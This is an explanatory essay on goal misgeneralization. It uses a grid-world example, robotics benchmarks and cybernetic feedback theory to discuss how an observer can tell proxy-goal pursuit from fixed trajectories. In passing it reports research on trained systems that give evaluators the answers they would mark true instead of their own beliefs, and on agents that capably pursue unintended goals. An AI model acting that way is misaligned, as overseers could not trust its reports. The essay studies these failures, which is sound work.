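# Goal Pursuit or Fixed Trajectory: What Shows That an Agent Has a Proxy Goal

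## How different policies can produce the same behaviour

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it pursued a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Most reported cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the best known, an agent playing the video game CoinRun ran to the end of each level and generally ignored a coin that the experimenters had put somewhere else.

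Such an agent may have missed the coin because it had the wrong goal and was aiming at something else. It may also have been repeating movements that used to succeed, or reacting to whatever was in front of it, without aiming at anything. These policies can produce identical behaviour in the situations the agent trained on. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules by minimax search, which assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. The other looks up its move for each position in a giant table. They make the same moves until somebody changes the rules. If three in a row now loses, the searching program plays to avoid it, while the other keeps playing the old moves.

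### Four policies in one grid

In one example, an agent trains in a grid three rows high and nine columns wide, surrounded by a wall. The agent starts on the third square of the middle row, and a coin lies on the ninth square, at the right-hand end of the same row. At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or a block has no effect. Touching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, which otherwise ends after 20 steps. The layout stays the same throughout training.

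A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions that results when the agent follows its policy from some starting state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies grids of this kind, uses the notation π(a | s) for a policy, meaning the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy also covers states that the agent never enters. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because an observer wants to know the policy but records only trajectories.

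The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. Here it contains a single layout. The test distribution is the range of situations the agent meets afterwards. The intended goal is what the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue, here touching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training, such as reaching the ninth square of the middle row.

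Four policies would all do perfectly in training:

- A (replay): move right six times, then stand still, whatever happens.
- B (rightward): move right whenever the next square is free. At a block, step round it and back into the same row. At the end wall, which leaves no way round, stop.
- C (old place): take the shortest free route to the ninth square of the middle row and stay there.
- D (coin): take the shortest free route to the coin, wherever it lies.

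Policy A produces a fixed trajectory, a sequence of actions that continues whether or not it achieves its usual outcome. Policy B is a reactive rule, which maps the present input directly to an action, and the only input it needs is the state of the squares around the agent. Policies C and D produce goal pursuit, which is behaviour that varies with circumstances so as to bring about one outcome. That outcome is a proxy goal for C and the intended goal for D.

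In training each of the four takes six steps to the right and touches the coin. A million more runs of the same layout would add nothing. The differences appear only when something changes:

| Change to the training layout | A (replay) | B (rightward) | C (old place) | D (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coin | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| Start two squares further left | Stops two squares short | Coin | Coin | Coin |
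| Start one row lower | Far end of the bottom row, just below the coin | Far end of the bottom row, just below the coin | Coin | Coin |
| Block on the sixth square of the middle row | Stuck against the block | Round the block to the coin | Round the block to the coin | Round the block to the coin |
| Coin moved to the sixth square of the top row | Old place | Old place | Old place | Coin |
| End wall open, coin not moved | Coin | Coin | Coin | Coin |
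| End wall open, coin moved to the top row | Old place | Through the wall and onwards | Old place | Coin |
| Start two squares left and one row lower, coin moved to the top row | Seventh square of the bottom row | Ninth square of the bottom row | Old place | Coin |

No single change could distinguish all four policies. C and D behave differently only when the coin has moved, so the change would have to be moving the coin. But A, B and C ignore the coin, so if nothing else changes, they behave just as they did in training. Distinguishing all four requires at least two changes together, as in the last row of the table.

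Whether a test distinguishes the policies also depends on its details. Moving the start to the left distinguishes the replay from the other policies, whereas moving it down a row separates A and B from C and D but not from each other. Opening the end wall doesn't help if the coin lies in front of it, because every policy touches the coin, which ends the run. If the experimenter puts the coin on the fifth square of the middle row, all four policies collect it, although three of them do so by accident.

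### Why training does not choose between them

Training selects policies by their reward, and the four policies earn the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by treating a goal as a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to every step from a state s by an action a to a next state s′. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The training grid is non-distinguishing for "reach the old place" and "reach the coin", while the grid with the coin in the top row is distinguishing. More loosely, a distinguishing environment is any test situation in which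 two hypotheses about an agent predict different behaviour. A layout can distinguish some pairs of policies but not others. For example, moving only the coin to the top row separates C from D but not A from C.

A few distinguishing layouts in training may not be enough to rule out C. If the coin lies out of the way in one training layout in a hundred, D averages a reward of 1 per run and C averages 0.99. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce C. In a world where the coin lies out of the way nine times in ten, C averages 0.1 while D still averages 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if distinguishing layouts are no more frequent in training than the training process's tolerance for error, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and does badly on the intended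 one. The theorem doesn't establish which policy a particular learning method will tend to find.

Different policies can also produce the same behaviour in AI systems trained to answer questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe how such training could produce either a system that reports its own beliefs or one that gives whatever answer the human evaluators would mark as true. The two give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

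Robotics has a current example of this ambiguity that is hard to resolve. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. Several succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the positions of the objects. Two of the three models they tested fell to 0% success, and the third reached 38% at best. The arm moved to where the object had been in the demonstrations. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually was.

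Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rote memorization of action sequences and layouts. The arm clearly fails to track the object, but it may have memorized either a sequence of actions or a place. Moving the object corresponds to the moved-coin row of the table, where A, B and C all end up in the same spot. An arm that steered flexibly towards a remembered location would also miss the moved object. Starting the arm from an unfamiliar position, or nudging it on the way, could help distinguish the two by showing whether it still reaches that location.

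Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked directly whether such models pick out the object or replay a movement tied to its old location, and noted that the two always go together in training. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and wrote it back into the model during another. When they did this with a physical arm and placed the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording, the gripper closed at the recorded position in all 50 runs. But feeding recorded activity into a network at every step partly dictates the recorded movement, so the result is weaker evidence about the untouched model than the simpler experiments with moved objects are.

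### The hard case

It is easy to say that Policy A doesn't pursue a goal, and fairly easy to accept that Policy C does. Policy B is harder to classify, because it is more than a blind sequence but isn't clearly aimed at an end state. It copes with blocks and reaches the right-hand end from any starting square, in whatever row it is in. Anyone watching it in an ordinary layout would probably say it was trying to get to the end. Yet its rule contains no end state, and when the wall opens, the agent goes straight past the place the observer would have called its target.

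Finding a reward function that a policy maximizes does not show that the policy pursues a goal, because every policy maximizes some reward function. A defender of the goal reading can reply that the onlooker named the wrong target, and that B's goal is to be as far to the right as possible. A reward function that gives 1 for every step to the right does make B optimal in all the layouts above, apart from minor objections about detours, and a reward function is all that Abdel Sadek and colleagues require of a goal. But A's replay is also optimal if the state includes a step counter and the reward function gives 1 for each move that matches the recorded list.

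A better test is a pocket, walled on three sides and open only to the left. An agent that had the goal of being as far right as possible, and could plan, would back out to the left and go round. Policy B, as written above, would stay in the pocket until time ran out. If an agent does back out, policy B doesn't describe it, but this doesn't establish that the agent has a goal, because a longer rule with a clause about pockets would produce the same behaviour. Some such rule can be written to fit the results of any set of experiments. At some point, though, a rule extended in this way becomes a worse account of the agent than the goal it was meant to replace. Much of the difference between the criteria in this field is in where they place that point and how they measure it.

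Langosco and colleagues tested their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares how well goals and simple rules predict a trajectory, on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Their examples were a memorized path with random wandering elsewhere, reliable travel to the goal's old location, and reliable travel to its new one, which correspond roughly to A, C and D. The definition classified these correctly, but none of the examples corresponded to B.

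### Breakdown and competent error

The distinction matters beyond a missed coin because the two kinds of policy fail differently when circumstances change. An agent that replays a fixed sequence stops acting competently in new situations, whatever its goal, which is a capability failure. If the agent is instead pursuing a proxy goal, it applies its full competence to the wrong end.

An Atari-playing program called the Brute is an almost pure example of policy A. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how it records the sequences of moves it has tried and follows the best one so far. This worked because in the original Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games used to compare agents, the same sequence of moves always led to the same result. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN,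 a neural network that picks its moves from the recent screens. The researchers then made the game randomly repeat the previous move instead of the new one a quarter of the time. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the same change took the Brute from 1,432 points to 148 and DQN from 673 to 687. The scores from the original games did not show that the Brute was replaying memorised moves.

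*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways, once by breaking down and once by competently doing the wrong thing. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order with the help of an expert partner that led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing, or acting at random, usually earns a reward of about 0 or 1 in that environment. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated a large negative reward. It did far worse than an agent that had broken down, because it could still navigate.

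Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence risks only accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states. This seems right as a comparison of extremes, but a robot arm that merely repeats a stored movement can still do a lot of damage if it is among people and glassware.

The two faults also need different remedies. Varying the starting position and scattering blocks around the grid during training would eliminate A but not C, which already handles those changes. Eliminating C would require training layouts with the coin in other places. More varied training can even replace A's fault with C's. Langosco and colleagues list a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because without that diversity agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions.

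Whether the replay counts as pursuing a goal depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view it as performing that task well there, and they do not require any inner representation of the goal. The replay meets this condition, because in the grid where only the coin has moved, A performs the task "go to the old place" flawlessly. A further condition excludes it. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they gauge by whether a little extra tuning would bring out the ability. C has a general skill of reaching squares and would need only a new destination, whereas A has no such skill to redirect.

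### Whether there is a goal, and which one

Most claims that an agent has learned the wrong goal conflate whether it is pursuing a goal at all with which goal it is pursuing. Evidence about one is often not evidence about the other. Moving the coin rules out D, which narrows down the goals an agent could have, but it doesn't distinguish the proxy goal from the replay or the rightward rule. Moving the start or adding a block helps show whether the agent has a goal, but can't show whether that goal is the coin or the coin's old location.

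Failure doesn't reliably show that an agent lacks a goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. Suppose policy D could not detect a coin in the top row. It would miss the moved coin as surely as C does, but for a different reason.

An agent's behaviour leaves open how finely to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse heading for cheese is after this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since one can swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand and watch what it does. But they are right that each such experiment settles one ambiguity and leaves others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents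 from Behaviour*, derive a related theoretical limit. Even if we assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent, its past behaviour only places bounds on what it will do in a new environment. Policy D, which touches the coin in every layout in the table, is also ambiguous. It may be after coins, anything round and yellow, or whatever ends the run soonest, and we would need to add new objects to the grid to tell which.

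## Feedback and the correction of disturbances

An agent pursuing an outcome should correct its course when something pushes it away from that outcome, whereas an agent replaying a fixed trajectory should continue as before. The idea that pursuing a goal consists in correcting errors comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is an early and influential statement of the idea. It classifies behaviour only by what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, ignoring the object's materials and inner workings, so that the same terms apply to a cat and a torpedo.

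### The 1943 classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour very broadly, as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, like that of a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random.

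Rosenblueth and colleagues explain purposeful behaviour more clearly through their examples than through their definition. A clock has a purpose for its owner and runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose or fire it at random, and hitting a target is no part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers according to where its target is, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful. They concede that their definition is vague, but they think the concept is too useful to give up. They argue that people who decide to drink from a glass of water choose that purpose rather than the series of muscle contractions that carries it out.

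Purposeful behaviour can be divided further by whether it involves feedback. Negative feedback here means that an object's current distance from a goal controls what it does, so that it holds back output that would carry it past the goal. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the original input without correcting anything. Behaviour with negative feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to without predicting anything, while a cat predicts the mouse's path and runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the stone's and the target's, and shooting with a bow or a sling is more complicated still.

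Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that signals from the eye could hardly alter the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues also mention a machine set to hit a light that it cannot sense.

These examples fit badly with an earlier statement in the same article, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" to direct the behaviour. The snake did receive signals from its goal, since it saw the frog before it struck, but they came too early to correct the movement. The snake's behaviour is therefore consistent with a need for signals, but it doesn't show a need for negative feedback, because a glimpse beforehand isn't an error signal. The machine that cannot sense light receives no signals from its goal at any time. The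 person who set it up presumably saw the light, but then the purpose seems to belong to that person, and the machine is in the same position as the gun.

Policy A, the replay, closely resembles that machine. Training has set it to hit a coin that it cannot sense. The 1943 classification does not make clear whether A belongs with the gun or among the purposeful objects, but its account of feedback gives a workable criterion. A small calculation shows what that criterion involves.

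### A feedback loop in numbers

Imagine a boat that is supposed to stay on a straight line. Let x be its distance to the right of the line in metres, d the distance that the wind alone would carry it, and o the distance that the steering carries it. Let r be the position that the steering aims for, usually called the reference value. Then

x = o + d

o = G(r − x)

The number G is the gain, which determines how strongly the steering responds to an error. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = Gr − Gx + d, and therefore

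x = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

With r = 0, G = 9 and d = 10, the steering contributes −9 and the boat ends up 1 metre off its line, compared with 10 metres without feedback. The loop divides the effect of every disturbance by 1 + G, so a gain of 99 would reduce the error to 10 centimetres. The error never reaches zero, because in this simple loop the rudder stays turned only while some error remains. An integrating controller, which keeps adding to its output as long as there is any error, can remove a steady error completely.

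Now compare a boat whose rudder somebody has fixed in one position, with an effect of −10:

| Effect of the wind (d) | No steering | Fixed output of −10 | Feedback with G = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The entries are the boat's final distances from its line. If the wind always has an effect of 10, the fixed rudder does slightly better than feedback, so training only in that wind would tend to favor the fixed rudder. The wind has to change before the results show that only the feedback boat corrects for it.

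Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots each time it turns, swings back harder, and eventually misses the light. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calculates when this happens in a loop that acts in separate steps. If the boat above responds at each step with the full correction for its last error, its position goes from 10 to −80 and then to 730. Suppose instead that the output moves only a fraction K of the way to its newly calculated value. With K = 0.1, the boat reaches its final position of 1 in a single step. With K = 0.15, it overshoots to −3.5 and then 3.25 before settling, and with K = 0.2 it swings between 10 and −8 forever. In general, the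 best fraction is 1/(1 + G), and the loop becomes unstable at twice that. So an agent that swings wildly around a target may still be pursuing it, and the swings may be a capability failure.

### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers built a theory of psychology on feedback loops. According to his perceptual control theory, organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values, and they vary their movements as needed to do so. Powers (1990) points out in *DEMO1* that the world outside the laboratory is so changeable that no single action will always produce the required result. An observer who wants to know what somebody is doing should therefore look for what stays constant while the movements vary. The quantity that a system keeps near some value in this way is called its controlled variable.

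Powers's test for the controlled variable is a procedure for finding it:

1. Guess a variable that the agent may be controlling.
2. Work out how much a particular disturbance would change that variable if the agent did nothing to compensate.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how much the variable actually changes.
4. If it changes about as much as predicted, drop the guess. If it changes much less, find out what the agent did to oppose the disturbance, and check that the agent has to sense the variable in order to control it.
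5. Revise the guess, and choose a disturbance that would affect the new variable differently from the old one.

For the boat, the predicted change is 10 metres and the actual change is 1 metre, so its distance from the line is a good candidate.

In one of Powers's experiments, the subject sat in front of a screen with four short bars of light, each moving up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four bars at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one bar and held it steady. An observer watching only the handle could not have known which bar the subject had chosen, since every movement of the handle affected all four. To identify it, Powers calculated what each bar's variance, a measure of how widely a quantity fluctuates, would have been if the handle and the disturbance had been unrelated, and compared this with the bar's actual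 variance.

In the boat example, the wind's effect on the boat's position has a standard deviation of 10, and the steering's effect has a standard deviation of 9. If the two were unrelated, the variance of the position would be 100 + 81 = 181. It is actually 1, because the steering opposes the wind. Powers turned this comparison of expected and actual variance into a score that is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for a stabilised one. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, it began to wander like the rest, but covering the others made no difference.

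A controlled variable can be a relation between things as well as the position of one thing. Powers also asked subjects to keep some other aspect of the display constant without telling them which. Once they understood the request, they could keep two bars level with each other while both drifted, or keep three bars in a straight line. He counted at least 16 quantities that a person could control with the one handle, though only one at a time. *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a book by the psychologist Richard Marken, uses Romeo's distance from Juliet as an example of a controlled variable.

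This is why the last step of the procedure matters. In *Just Following Instructions*, a demonstration by Marken, a person adjusts the size of a disc on a screen while other discs surround it. As long as the surrounding discs stay the same, the person seems to be controlling the disc's size. When they change, the person turns out to be controlling its size relative to theirs. The guess that the person was controlling the disc's size had passed every test in which the two coincided. The old place and the coin likewise coincide throughout an agent's training in the grid.

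### The four policies under the test

Suppose an experimenter guesses that the agent controls its distance from the coin. The agent starts as it did in training, and the experimenter interferes after the agent's second step. The table gives the agent's final distance from the coin in squares, counting moves up, down, left and right.

| Interference after the second step | Predicted if nothing compensates | A (replay) | B (rightward) | C (old place) | D (coin) |
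|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the agent two squares left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the agent down one row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the coin to the sixth square of the top row | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only D keeps the distance at zero throughout. Hiding the coin from D's sensors without moving it would be equivalent to Powers's cardboard. If D still went straight to the coin, it would have to be tracking something else that moved with the coin.

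A compensates for none of the disturbances, so the prediction is exactly right in every test. C fails only when the coin moves, which suggests that it controls its distance from the coin's old place. Moving the coin does not disturb that variable, and C keeps it at zero in all three tests. But the old place is also next to the right-hand wall, so C could also be controlling its distance from the wall. An experimenter could test this by lengthening the grid by two squares. As defined, C would still go to the ninth square, while an agent controlling its distance from the wall would go on to the eleventh.

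B corrects the push to the left but not the push downwards. The wall is part of the reason B seems to control its column (how far to the right it is) but not its row. B provides the energy for moving right, but the wall stops it. In the earlier layout with the end wall open and the coin moved, B ran straight past the old place. (A version of this experiment exists for CoinRun, with a wall that the agent can pass through.) Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, remarks that a nail can hold something in place very well, but we would not call it a control system. A control system draws on a source of energy to keep a variable at its reference value. The prediction in the second step of the test therefore has to include everything in the environment that would hold the variable steady anyway. Otherwise, the experimenter will credit the agent with what the wall does.

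B might instead be controlling something else, such as its speed to the right. A steady push to the left can't reliably test this in the grid, because an agent there can move only one square per step. A driver controlling a car's speed would press the accelerator harder against such a push, but a push of one square per step would hold the agent still whether or not it was controlling its speed. As Kennaway notes, the test works only with disturbances that the system is strong enough and fast enough to handle.

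The test is also harder to interpret with real robots because, as Moore (2016) notes in *PCT and Beyond*, negative feedback is endemic in robotics, particularly in the lowest levels of motor control. A robot arm may have a network that replays a stored sequence of joint angles, and underneath it motor controllers that enforce each angle against resistance. If somebody nudges such an arm, it will return to its path. The test would correctly find that joint angles are controlled variables, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the arm has the goal of reaching the object, or even the place. To test for those goals, the disturbance would have to create a situation that the stored sequence can't recover from, for example by blocking one route while leaving another open. A trajectory can also be the goal itself, as in an experiment where Powers asked subjects to keep a bar moving in a slow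 rhythm. When he added a random disturbance, the bar kept its rhythm while the subjects' handle movements became irregular. Regular behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an agent has no goal.

### Why watching is not enough

Kennaway shows that good control can remove the correlations between what an agent perceives and what it does. An observer who records both and looks for those correlations may therefore miss the variables the agent controls.

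In the main example, O is the controller's output, P is the perception that it controls, R is the reference value and D is the disturbance. As with the boat, P = O + D. But this is an integrating controller, whose output changes at a rate of k(R − P). Kennaway set k to 100 and R to zero, let D vary smoothly and randomly over about a second at a time, and simulated 1,000 seconds. The correlations were as follows:

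| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only by way of perception | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these simulations, so the variables with direct causal links appear unrelated. The two variables without a direct link appear almost perfectly related. Many methods for inferring causes from observations assume Faithfulness, which means that two variables are uncorrelated only where the pattern of causal links requires it. Causally linked variables can also be uncorrelated if separate influences cancel exactly. Producing this cancellation is the function of a control system, but these methods treat it as too unlikely to matter.

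When R is zero, the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. A quantity that varies within limits is rising about as often as it is falling at any given level, so its level is uncorrelated with its rate of change. The perception is therefore uncorrelated with the output. In symbols, the integral of x(dx/dt) over time is ½x², which stays bounded, so the average of x(dx/dt) tends to zero as the recording gets longer.

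Not every feedback loop hides the connection between perception and output. The boat's output is G(r − x), so when r is fixed, output and perception have a correlation of −1. In practice, small measurement errors can still hide the connection, because a well-controlled variable hardly moves. The better the boat controls its position, the more precise the observer's instrument has to be. If the position varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the correlation between the measured position and the steering weakens from −1 to about −0.32.

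People show the same pattern. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) reports a typical correlation of about 0.1 between the movements of the handle and the bar that the subject was controlling, and a correlation of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance. Yet the disturbance was invisible, and the subject could detect it only through its effect on the bar. An observer relying on the correlations would conclude that the subject was reacting to the disturbance and ignoring the bar. In Kennaway's household example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder because the thermostat turns the heating down. Someone who knew about the candle and the furnace but not the thermostat might look for the sensor that the furnace uses to detect candles.

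These mistakes bear on the difference between a reactive rule and goal pursuit. Suppose a second boat has a wind gauge but cannot sense its position, and follows the rule "steer by −0.9 times the effect of the wind". In every wind, it produces the same output as the feedback boat and ends up in the same place, so no one could tell the two apart even from a year of records. But suppose damage halves the effect of both rudders. In a wind of 10, the rule still gives an output of −9, and the boat ends up 5.5 metres off its line. The feedback boat senses the larger error and increases its output to −16.4, which leaves it only 1.8 metres off.

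Powers did this with people by having the computer distort the effect of the handle on the bar. When the distortion was mild, most subjects didn't notice it and held the bar as steady as before. But the relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to match the distortion, so the apparent law of how people respond to disturbances mostly described the equipment. Similarly, the rule "turn as far as the insect moves" perfectly fits a bird that turns its head to follow an insect, but it follows from the geometry of keeping an image in one place on the retina and reveals little about how the bird does so.

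An observer needs a known disturbance. Intervening is usually the surest way to get one, but disturbances sometimes occur naturally, and Powers thought his comparison of variances would work in natural settings where the observer can measure them. However, trying to fix a controlled variable at some value either overpowers the system, which may then behave atypically, or only adds another disturbance for the system to cancel. Kennaway compares the second outcome to meaning to perform surgery on the causal structure but attaching a prosthesis instead. Intervening is easier with simulated agents than with animals, because the experimenter can stop the simulation, move the agent to another square and start it again.

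### Aimed acts and absent goals

A feedback test can miss behaviour that has an aim. The snake does not correct its strike in flight, but where it strikes depends on where the frog was. Suppose a fifth policy for the grid looks at the layout once, works out the shortest route to the coin, and then carries out the moves without looking again. In the three tests above it scores 2, 1 and 4, the same as the replay. Yet if the experimenter moves the coin or the starting square before the run, this planner goes to the coin every time, so it seems wrong to put it in the same class as A. Disturbing the situation at different times avoids this problem. A disturbance before the agent looks shows whether the outcome governs its choice of route, and one during the run shows whether it monitors the result. An agent that fails the second kind of test may still have a goal.

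In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a harder problem, which concerns goals that don't exist. If purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal, then somebody who searches a drawer for keys that are in the car isn't behaving purposefully, because there are no keys in the drawer to give off signals. Nor is somebody who looks for the philosophers' stone. Goals that an agent never reaches raise a similar difficulty for the 1943 definition, which describes a goal as a final condition that the object attains.

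Perceptual control theory suggests a reply. The boat's reference value, r = 0, is a setting in the steering, not an object on the water that sends signals. The error is the difference between that setting and what the boat senses now. Powers identifies purpose with such internal reference signals, which an observer can detect only indirectly, as the states the system prefers. The person at the drawer has a reference, "keys in hand", and a perception that doesn't match it. Neither requires the keys to be in the drawer or even to exist.

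I think this answers the objection as it applies to the definition of purpose, but it means abandoning the original promise to define purpose entirely from the outside.

The test still fails when the goal is out of reach. Rummaging in a drawer for keys that aren't there never brings them any closer, so no variable stays steadier than predicted, and the test finds nothing. An experimenter can solve this by making the goal attainable. If somebody slips the keys into the drawer and the rummaging stops, that is evidence about what the search was for. Even for the philosophers' stone, an experimenter could plant a convincing fake. Similarly, an agent wandering through a level that has no coin may be searching or may be moving aimlessly, and putting a coin in its way is more informative than watching it for longer.

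### Thermostats, torpedoes and whose goal it is

A thermostat passes the test for the controlled variable. If someone opens a window, the heating comes on and the room cools less than it otherwise would. If someone covers the sensor, the thermostat can no longer control the temperature. Many people take this as a sign that the test is too weak to have anything to do with goals.

A defender of the test can accept that a thermostat passes it, because passing shows only that a system stabilises a certain variable against certain disturbances. A thermostat does this for one variable with one kind of action, and it cannot shut an open window. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed for differences of degree when they ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. Another scale is the range of starting points and routes that can lead a system to an outcome. The minimal sense of having a goal is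 useful for understanding how a trained agent will fail, even if we don't settle whether thermostats really want anything. We can use it to distinguish C from A and to predict which disturbances C will overcome on its way to the wrong square.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 definitions more generally. He observed that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a static object behaves when the things around it move. He also noted that the article never defines "correlation", and took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a clockwork mouse that runs down against the skirting board has reached the kind of final condition the definitions require. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained in reply that he objected to almost everything in their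 article.

The clockwork mouse is a fair objection to the definition of purposeful behaviour, which is loose enough to admit policy A as well. It has much less force against the narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback, because if the mouse is turned a few degrees, it doesn't correct its course and stops somewhere else. Taylor disagreed more deeply about what purpose is. Later in the exchange, he tied it to a desire for an outcome and a belief, possibly tacit, about how to bring that outcome about. On that view, error correction is not enough for purpose unless something like those states accompanies it.

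Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it but has none of its own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, revives this criticism and argues that a goal must originate in the agent that has it. On this account, organisms are such agents, while an artifact gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it.

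This view may well be right about the difference between a living thing and a torpedo, and the test for the controlled variable can't refute it, since the test measures only what a system holds steady. But the view fits proxy goals awkwardly. Somebody chose the torpedo's target, whereas policy C serves nobody's purpose when it pushes past every obstacle to reach the ninth square of the middle row, because its designers wanted it to get the coin. If artifacts have only the purposes that people give them, neither C's visits to that square nor A's have any purpose. Yet C will get there from a different starting square and A will not, so anyone who reserves the word "goal" for organisms still needs another word for that difference.

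## Reaching the same end from many starting points

Policies A and C behave identically in the training layout, so the difference that makes only C's behaviour goal-directed must lie in what each would do from other squares. From the 1940s onwards, several biologists and philosophers of science used this idea to define goal-directedness as a pattern across possible circumstances, in which a system acts differently in each but ends in the same state. Negative feedback can produce this pattern, but most of these definitions don't specify a mechanism.

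### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined a relation that he called directive correlation. It involves a state of the environment E, a response R, a later outcome G, and some earlier variable that influences both E and R. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if two conditions hold:

- Varying the earlier variable within some range changes both E and R.
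- The pairs of E and R that result all lead to G, and any other pairing of the same values would fail to.

Suppose an experimenter puts the coin at the right-hand end of the top, middle or bottom row before each run. The earlier variable is the experimenter's choice, E is the coin's row, and R is whether the agent moves up a row, stays in its row or moves down a row on its way across. Three of the nine pairings of E and R lead to the coin, and policy D produces exactly those three. The other policies stay in the middle row every time, so their response isn't correlated with the coin's row. If the experimenter varies the agent's starting row instead, C's response is directively correlated with the starting row with respect to the old place, while A's and B's are not.

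Sommerhoff's later account, summarised in *A Sharper Image* (2020), treats goal-directedness as an objective property that an observer can discover by watching a system over time, without assuming hidden mental states. The account also requires the results to be unlikely in advance. An agent that picked one of the three responses at random would find the coin in all three layouts one time in 27, but that figure depends on which responses the observer counts as possible.

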